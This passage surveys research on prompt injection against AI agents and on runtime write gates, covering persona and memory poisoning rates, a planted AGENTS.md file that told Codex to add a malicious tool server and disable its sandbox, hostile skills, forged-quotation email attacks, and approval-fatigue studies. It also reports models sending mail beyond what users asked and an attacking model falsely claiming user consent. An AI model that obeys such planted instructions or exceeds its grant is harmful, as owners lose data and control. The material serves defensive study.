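In the *AutoRedClaw* benchmark, the attacker can act only through outside content. Li and colleagues tested the planting step with 30 cases per file and report, for each file, the share of cases in which OpenClaw stored the attacker's text.

| File | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md (operating instructions) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 56.7% | 86.7% |
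| SOUL.md (persona) | 76.7% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| USER.md (owner's profile) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MEMORY.md (remembered facts) | 70.0% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Skills | 40.0% | 23.3% | 50.0% | 76.7% |

The persona file was at least as easy to poison as ordinary memory with every model, although it has far more authority and an agent rarely needs to change it. Skills were harder to poison with three of the four models. This may be partly because the tasks were harder, since Sonnet 4.5 completed only 43.3% of the legitimate work in those cases.

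Attack success varied widely with the runtime. With GPT-5.4, attacks on AGENTS.md never succeeded on one runtime but succeeded in 76.7% of cases on another. The first runtime also completed fewer of the users' tasks (56.7% compared with 86.7%), so some of its resistance may come from doing less.

### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat it as standing instructions. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that someone had planted an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The company sells agent-monitoring software, which stopped the customer's agent from installing a known malicious package. The company's researchers traced the instruction to install the package to the planted file.

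*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file that looked like routine engineering notes but included, near the end, an instruction for Codex to add a tool server to its own configuration file. Codex starts such servers when it launches, and the command for this server installed a package. The command ran the installation through a macOS launcher, which according to Forever Security kept the installation outside Codex's control. The file also included an instruction to start a second Codex session with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off. Because the configuration file applies to the whole machine, the server would have started again in later sessions in any folder.

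A false instruction file thus led to a write in the capability store and a session without the usual policy. Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran. It never found out how the file had arrived, but it showed one possible route, a web page that saves the file without a click. BleepingComputer tested this page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default without asking but show a notification, while Brave asks first. For this route to work, the user still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, for example to tidy it.

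Forever Security ran the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine and says the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the real package ran once. In a separate test, the company wrote its own instruction file for Claude Code that redirected the agent's traffic to a server the company controlled. The redirect exposed a login token about half the time. The two rates don't compare the products fairly because the files and goals were different.

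The prevalence figures are less clear. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In its summary for managers, it instead says that employees at half of companies use coding agents at all. Both figures come from the company's customers, who may differ from other users.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. A runtime could instead hold back a downloaded instruction file until the user approves it, as operating systems already do with downloaded programs. It could also block instructions from a folder that websites can write to.

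A write gate would help here only if the labels were right. The browser wrote AGENTS.md, so the agent's runtime could not refuse that write. The runtime could have blocked the edit when Codex tried to change its own configuration. But if the runtime counts every instruction file in the current folder as the user's own, the request appears to come entirely from trusted sources. Requiring a person's approval before the agent adds any tool server would have worked regardless of the label.

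The case resembles an older one, the Rules File Backdoor, which involved the rules files that Copilot and Cursor read. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) cites the March 2025 disclosure by the firm Pillar Security.

### Skills and tools that turn hostile

An agent's owner usually installs a malicious skill directly, so the attacker doesn't need to inject anything first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, cite earlier studies that found over 300 malicious skills in collections such as ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, and hundreds more that leak passwords and keys through the model's context. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers. Criminals have therefore used this route, whereas CISA recorded no exploitation of the Copilot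 flaw.

A gate that refuses untrusted writes would not block most of these installations, because the owner asked for them. The owner has approved a name and a description, usually without reading the code. L3M's approach is more useful here because it limits a new tool to permissions the agent already has. Even so, if the agent can read private files and use the network, those permissions are enough for a malicious skill to steal the files.

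Approval can also become outdated. Wei and Xiong note that a tool's behaviour can change while its name and inputs stay the same, which security researchers call a rug pull. For example, a user might approve a tool that summarizes documents, and its publisher might later change the description to tell the model to include the contents of a password file. If the runtime recorded only the tool's name, the approval would still apply. Wei and Xiong propose that the runtime recheck a tool's declared effects whenever its version changes. A hash would detect a change to the description, but the code of a tool on someone else's server can change without affecting anything the agent sees.

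Updates to *hooks* raise the same problem. Hooks are scripts that the runtime runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* examines attacker-controlled hook updates. A hostile hook is especially dangerous because it is part of the runtime, so it may run before or in place of the checks meant to contain the model.

### What OpenClaw's code enforced in April 2026

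Maloyan and Namiot read the OpenClaw source code as of April 27, 2026, to determine which of its protections are enforced by software, and found three weaknesses.

First, the markers and warning around outside content go only into the model's context, and no later check reads them. The runtime could therefore identify an email as coming from outside when it arrived, but had lost that information by the time the model called a tool.

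The approval system has a similar gap. It prompts the owner before certain shell commands run, but it checks only the tool and the visible command, not where the data came from. It also doesn't cover other tool calls, such as those that schedule jobs, write to memory or create skills. This is why the emailed health check described earlier could get through.

The last weakness is the optional "rw" (read and write) setting mentioned earlier, which lets a sandboxed group-chat session save skills in the owner's workspace.

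OpenClaw's threat model treats every incoming channel as untrusted except the owner's paired direct messages. This is the right boundary, but the software did not enforce it. A contributor proposed defences that would track where content came from, but the project declined them. Maloyan and Namiot say this was because the proposal lacked empirical support.

The risk to an owner depends on the configuration. An emailed note could reach memory and later influence an outgoing message under what Maloyan and Namiot treat as the ordinary set-up. The scheduled-job and startup-file attacks need a more permissive set-up, with the scheduler and unrestricted network access enabled, and the skill attack needs the "rw" setting. Reading the code confirmed that several of these routes exist, but could not show whether memory search would retrieve the poisoned note or whether a given model would write a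 harmful skill. Maloyan and Namiot mark both points as unconfirmed.

The findings may apply to other products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026, describes OpenClaw as highly representative because companies often imitate or copy influential open-source agents. This is the judgement of people who test such systems, not a count of products with the same flaws.

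### Hundreds of ordinary bugs in the runtime

A well-designed runtime can still contain programming errors, and Zhang and colleagues studied those in OpenClaw. They collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They could recover the faulty code for 446 of them. The maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of these critical and 134 high. A popular open-source project attracts many people looking for bugs, so the total doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than products with fewer advisories.

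Several common types of error would let an attacker bypass a write gate:

| Error | Advisories | How it could defeat a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | A caller reaches an action that a check should have refused |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file name contains steps that lead out of the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Part of an argument runs as a separate command |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | The list omits a dangerous command or location |
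| Following links | 15 | A harmless-looking name leads to a protected file |
| Change between check and use | 10 | The file changes after the gate has approved it |

Other advisories concern labels. In one, the runtime copied the name of a workspace folder into the system prompt, so an attacker who could name the folder could put text in the most trusted part of the context. Labels on emails or web pages would not have helped, because the runtime itself had put the folder name in a trusted position.

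Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories published before April 1, then tested the scanners on the 217 that followed. Adding the new rules to the usual ones raised the share of later flaws detected from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The improvement was greatest for errors with a recognizable form in the code. For example, Semgrep's usual rules detected none of the 15 link-following flaws, and the new ones detected 13. Flaws that depend on what the developer intended, such as an item missing from a list, remained hard to find.

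These rates are generous, because a scanner received credit for a warning anywhere in a file that the repair had changed. With the new rules, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings on OpenClaw's code from June 2026. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each scanner, and 3 of each 25 (12%) matched a real vulnerability pattern.

### Gaps in the protection of file paths

Two of the six confirmed patterns concern file paths and can leave a protected folder exposed. In one, the code tests whether a path begins with the name of the permitted folder. If the agent may write to `/home/ana/work`, this test also allows `/home/ana/work-private`. The check has to compare whole folder names instead.

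The other pattern involves hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. A write gate can resolve a symbolic link to the file it points to, but a hard link has no pointer to follow. If an attacker creates a second name for the settings file inside a permitted folder, a write to that name passes the path check. The runtime can detect this by checking how many names the file has or by comparing its identity with that of each protected file.

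The remaining confirmed patterns include a sandbox that is off by default and an authorization function that allows requests by default. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the code fits these patterns, which is weaker than showing that an attacker could exploit it. They studied only OpenClaw, so the rate in other agents is unknown.

Operators can also leave files exposed. One of Maiti's nine agents kept all its stored credentials in a configuration file with Unix permissions 664, which let every account on the machine read the file and other accounts in its group write to it. Another agent's shell startup file contained 12 keys for outside services, including a GitHub token.

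Maiti's remedies operate outside the agent. A separate process holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, so a hijacked agent has no access to the keys. The network blocks any destination not on the agent's allowlist. In the health-check example, an allowlist would probably have stopped the scheduled job's reports from reaching the attacker, even though the job had passed every check. The protection is limited because Maiti's research agents are allowed to contact GitHub, where an attacker can open an account.

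### Tool servers that anyone can call

Labels also depend on the services that supply an agent's data. The measurement that Wei and Xiong cite comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible tool servers, then sent each one the opening message of the Model Context Protocol, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. A manual check of 100 found one that was not a real tool server.

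| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the share with serious leaks is lower than 40.55%. But in at least one serious case, a company had mistakenly left an internal customer database open, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

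All 119 tested OAuth servers had at least one flaw, but the selection process probably favored servers that were less well protected than average. The researchers began with the 1,118 servers that let new client programs register automatically, because they could test these without individual arrangements. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls. The remaining 119 had 325 flaws between them, some of which could let an attacker take over a user's account. Disclosing the flaws led to nine official vulnerability records.

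A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This count includes servers with fixed tokens as well as those with no authentication. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Many fixed tokens were predictable or empty, so they sometimes provided no protection. Across a pool of 640 servers, the study found 687 tools that let anyone who connected run shell commands.

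If one of these servers lets strangers add records and the agent's runtime accepts everything the tool returns as trusted, the agent receives the strangers' text under a misleading label.

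## The argument that context, not form, decides what is legitimate

Types, labels and write gates limit what a message can do, but they don't judge whether its contents are true. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that legitimacy depends on that judgement and that no fixed rule can replace it.

### When a message has to decide the action

One example is an email that asks a company's agent for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and employees routinely ask for refunds this way. It is dangerous only if the approval is false. A defence that stops emails from influencing payments blocks the fraud, but it also blocks refunds that the department head really did approve.

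In much ordinary work, including many of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to take instructions from the data it reads. It learns whom to pay from a bill and what to fix from a bug report. Skills and saved memories consist of instructions by design. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that a defence cannot separate instructions from data in such work without preventing the agent from doing it.

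Typing doesn't solve the refund problem, because a true/false field accepts "approved" whether or not the claim is true. A label doesn't solve it either, because it can show that the email came from an employee but not whether the department head agreed.

### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a laboratory may send a test result to the patient's doctor but not the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to any action an agent might take. They describe each action with five parameters, applied here to the refund.

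| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which pays |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority may the agent act? | The department head's approval |

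An agent that has identified all five must still decide whether the action is legitimate, for example by asking whether it serves the user's interests.

Many familiar attacks supply a false value for one parameter. An attacker who imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and one who tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions claims an authority they lack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that as models learn to resist such wording, attackers will turn to plausible claims about the context.

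### The impossibility argument

From this they argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every context-based attack without blocking some legitimate requests. The argument has five steps, each followed by an assessment.

1. *An attacker can state a false value for any parameter, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the statement were true.* This holds for anything the agent learns from the message. It does not hold for values the runtime gets elsewhere, such as the permanent user ID that Discord attaches to an account.
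2. *The agent cannot distinguish the false statement from a true one.* This holds when the agent has no other evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a signature, a question to the user or a check against records can settle some claims. But each covers only part of the problem. A signature can show who sent the refund request, but not that the department head approved it.
3. *Even if the agent has every parameter right, an attacker can mislead it about whether the action is justified.* For example, an email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client is about to leave. Such an appeal can sway a model or a person. It has no effect on a gate with a fixed rule, which also refuses when the client really is about to leave.
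4. *The policy must therefore treat the true and false requests alike, and will get one of them wrong.* This follows whenever the two look identical to the agent, as a short proof in the paper confirms.
5. *Attackers can invent endless contexts, so a fully autonomous agent will always face this trade-off.* This step has the least support. The proof assumes that an indistinguishable pair exists, and the paper acknowledges that some deployments may not have one. A write gate also needs evidence for only a short list of actions, however many contexts an attacker invents.

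The proof compares a situation in which an action *a* is appropriate with one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. In both, the agent observes the same information *o*, which includes the results of any checks. If the agent performs *a* with probability *p* after observing *o*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or higher.

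The theorem fixes the sum of the two error rates, but the designer can choose how to divide it between them. A gate that always refuses (*p* = 0) never carries out the attack but always blocks the legitimate request. Whether that is sensible depends on the cost of each error. If installing a malicious tool would cost a company 1,000 times as much as delaying a genuine request, always refusing is cheaper on average when more than about one request in 1,000 is an attack. For small refunds the ratio is much lower, and a company might reasonably accept some fraud.

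The theorem may not apply when the runtime can check independent evidence. If it checks an approval system that only department heads can write to, a true claim and a false one produce different observations. The ambiguity returns if the attacker can also write to that system, or if the department head approved the refund in conversation and left no record. A strict gate would refuse the unrecorded refund, which is unfair to the employee but pays no attacker. A gate that demands evidence will therefore refuse some legitimate requests. A gate that decides from the message alone is worse, since it must either refuse every such message or let some attacks through.

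### What the experiments tested

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause. In one version, the clause is a claim of authority, such as a claim that company policy already allows the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it is only a statement that an automated reply would be fine.

The first test was whether two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart from the email alone. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to one without it, was 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The emails contain none of the typical attack wording that such classifiers are designed to detect, so this result shows that the classifiers are unsuited to this problem.

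The researchers then gave the emails to two models with a tool for sending mail. The user either asked only for a summary or authorized replies. SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection.

| Share of cases in which the model sent an email | Summary only, neutral clause | Summary only, authority claim | Replies authorized, neutral clause | Replies authorized, authority claim |
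|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The rate in the two summary-only columns should be zero. The authority claim raised it by only three or four percentage points, so the models' main failure was exceeding the user's request, whatever the email claimed. A runtime that withheld the sending tool during summary tasks would have prevented all of these errors.

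Attacks tailored to the context were far more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an email assistant running on the same model in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorized sending. The attacker had the assistant's instructions, feedback from a judge model, and three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread, where the assistant treated it as the user's instruction. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

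The assistant had instructions to send mail without checking with the user whenever it judged this appropriate. This is the fully autonomous case that the impossibility argument describes. A runtime that labels data by channel would instead mark the whole thread, including the forged quotation, as coming from the outside sender.

Attacks that relied only on persuasion rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes broke its rules and claimed that the user had agreed.

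Two further tests involved no deception. In 300 conversations, the user allowed someone to request a certain kind of action, and that person later made a request outside that scope. The models complied with 29.9% to 36.2% of these requests when they were the person's first, and with 7.0% to 24.5% when they came after permitted requests.

In the other test, a colleague's email requested an internal task that the user had authorized and a message to an outsider that the user had not. The models often treated authorization for the first as covering the second. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The runtime could enforce that rule by checking recipients, without relying on the model.

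All these experiments tested models or classifiers, and none included an external write gate. The closest evidence is Narisetty and colleagues' small test of Progent. The adaptive attack in that test also included a claim of prior approval and rarely succeeded, but they tried only one template.

Newer models may also be harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that all 720 injection attempts in an evaluation by Trajectory Labs failed against three later Claude models with an automatic reviewer switched on. But the attacks had been tuned against an older model, so the test was easier than one in which the attacker learns from each failure.

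### Limiting actions without judging each request

Wei and Xiong cite the claim that agents may always fall for injections as a reason to put authorization outside the model. Their gate allows only the effects listed in the user's grant, so it doesn't need to check whether an email is honest. If a refund agent may pay only employees' registered accounts, and at most $2,000 a day, some refunds will still be wrong, but a false claim cannot cost the company more than that or send money to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues likewise suggest asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use, and whether that authority has limits.

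*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) adds that no defence can determine from a command's text whether its source is authentic. It says that Dual LLM separation approximates the right property.

For tasks where outside content must decide something, Wei and Xiong give each source one of three roles. *Data* may inform what the agent writes, *evidence* may settle a choice the grant left open, and *authority* may change the grant. The runtime assigns the role from the source, so a staff directory could settle who the user's manager is, while an email making the same claim would remain data. In the refund case, the company could give the approval system the evidence role. Legitimate outside information can then determine an action, but only if it comes from a source someone chose in advance. Wei and Xiong have not measured how well this scheme works in practice.

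Changes to protected stores are easier to restrict than ordinary actions. A refund agent might handle hundreds of claims a day, while its owner might add a tool only a few times a year and can add it directly. Refusing all outside requests to change tools or approval settings therefore blocks little legitimate work, except for agents that keep revising their own skills.

### How people handle approval prompts

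A gate can admit a true claim when independent records corroborate it. If no such records exist, a person has to approve the specific action, and people often do this badly.

One reason is *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to promote its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of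 the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Some users stop the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts did not explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" writes to the policy store, and a write gate permits this because the owner made the change.

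Asking people to set rules in advance may not help much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent that took 7 actions beyond its task. Those who wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Users in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, while people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6%.

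Better prompts do help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of prompt, with 80 people making 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe, such as sending an approved recipient a file built from data the user had said not to share.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
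|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Only 20 people used each version, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they might do worse where such requests are rare. Used as an automatic gate, the researchers' monitor reduced unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0% of attacked runs for one agent, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. It therefore makes sense to let software decide the cases that the records can settle and ask the owner only about the rest.

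An attentive owner can still be wrong about the facts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. With a one-time warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything suspicious, compared with 25.0% when alerts interrupted their work. In the email task, the alerts raised the figure only from 9.3% to 15%, which the researchers attribute to the effort of checking whether an email is authentic. The participants were reviewing an agent's work, not approving changes to its settings, but an owner judging an emailed claim faces the same difficulty.

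An approved action can also do more than the owner expects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a case where the user had approved one exact command for saving code changes. In 9 of 20 runs, a script already in the project added an unrelated edit to what the command saved. Wang then tied each approval to the agent, session, tool and arguments. This stopped other agents from reusing an approval, but it did not significantly reduce the script's unrelated edits, because the approved command had not changed. Maloyan and Namiot's digest would have the same limitation if the runtime can't detect what a command triggers.

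### A real administrator asks for a new tool

Suppose a company's IT administrator emails an agent and asks it to add a log-search tool before the next day's server migration. The request is genuine and useful, but an attacker could send an identical email from the administrator's hijacked account. A gate that accepts requests from that account would install the tool in both cases, while one that rejects all email requests would block both and delay the migration. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this trade-off.

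The company can avoid much of it by keeping a catalogue of approved tools that administrators edit through a separate login. The runtime would install a tool only if the catalogue lists that exact version. The email then only alerts the agent to the tool, so an attacker who imitates it can at most get the agent to install something the company has already vetted. If the attacker also controls the administrator's access to the catalogue, the check fails because genuine and false requests look identical again. Limiting new tools to the agent's existing permissions, as L3M does, would still contain some of the damage.

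If the tool is not in the catalogue, the owner has to decide. Such requests are rare, so fatigue matters less, but a message from a known colleague is persuasive. The approval prompt should state that the request came by email, what the tool could read and where it could send data. The owner can then call the administrator on a number they already have. The approval should also cover any scripts the installer runs, since these could do things the prompt does not mention. Alternatively, the administrator could add the tool directly in the agent's settings, which takes a few minutes. The refund agent has no such alternative, because each of its hundreds of daily claims may depend on an approval that nobody recorded.
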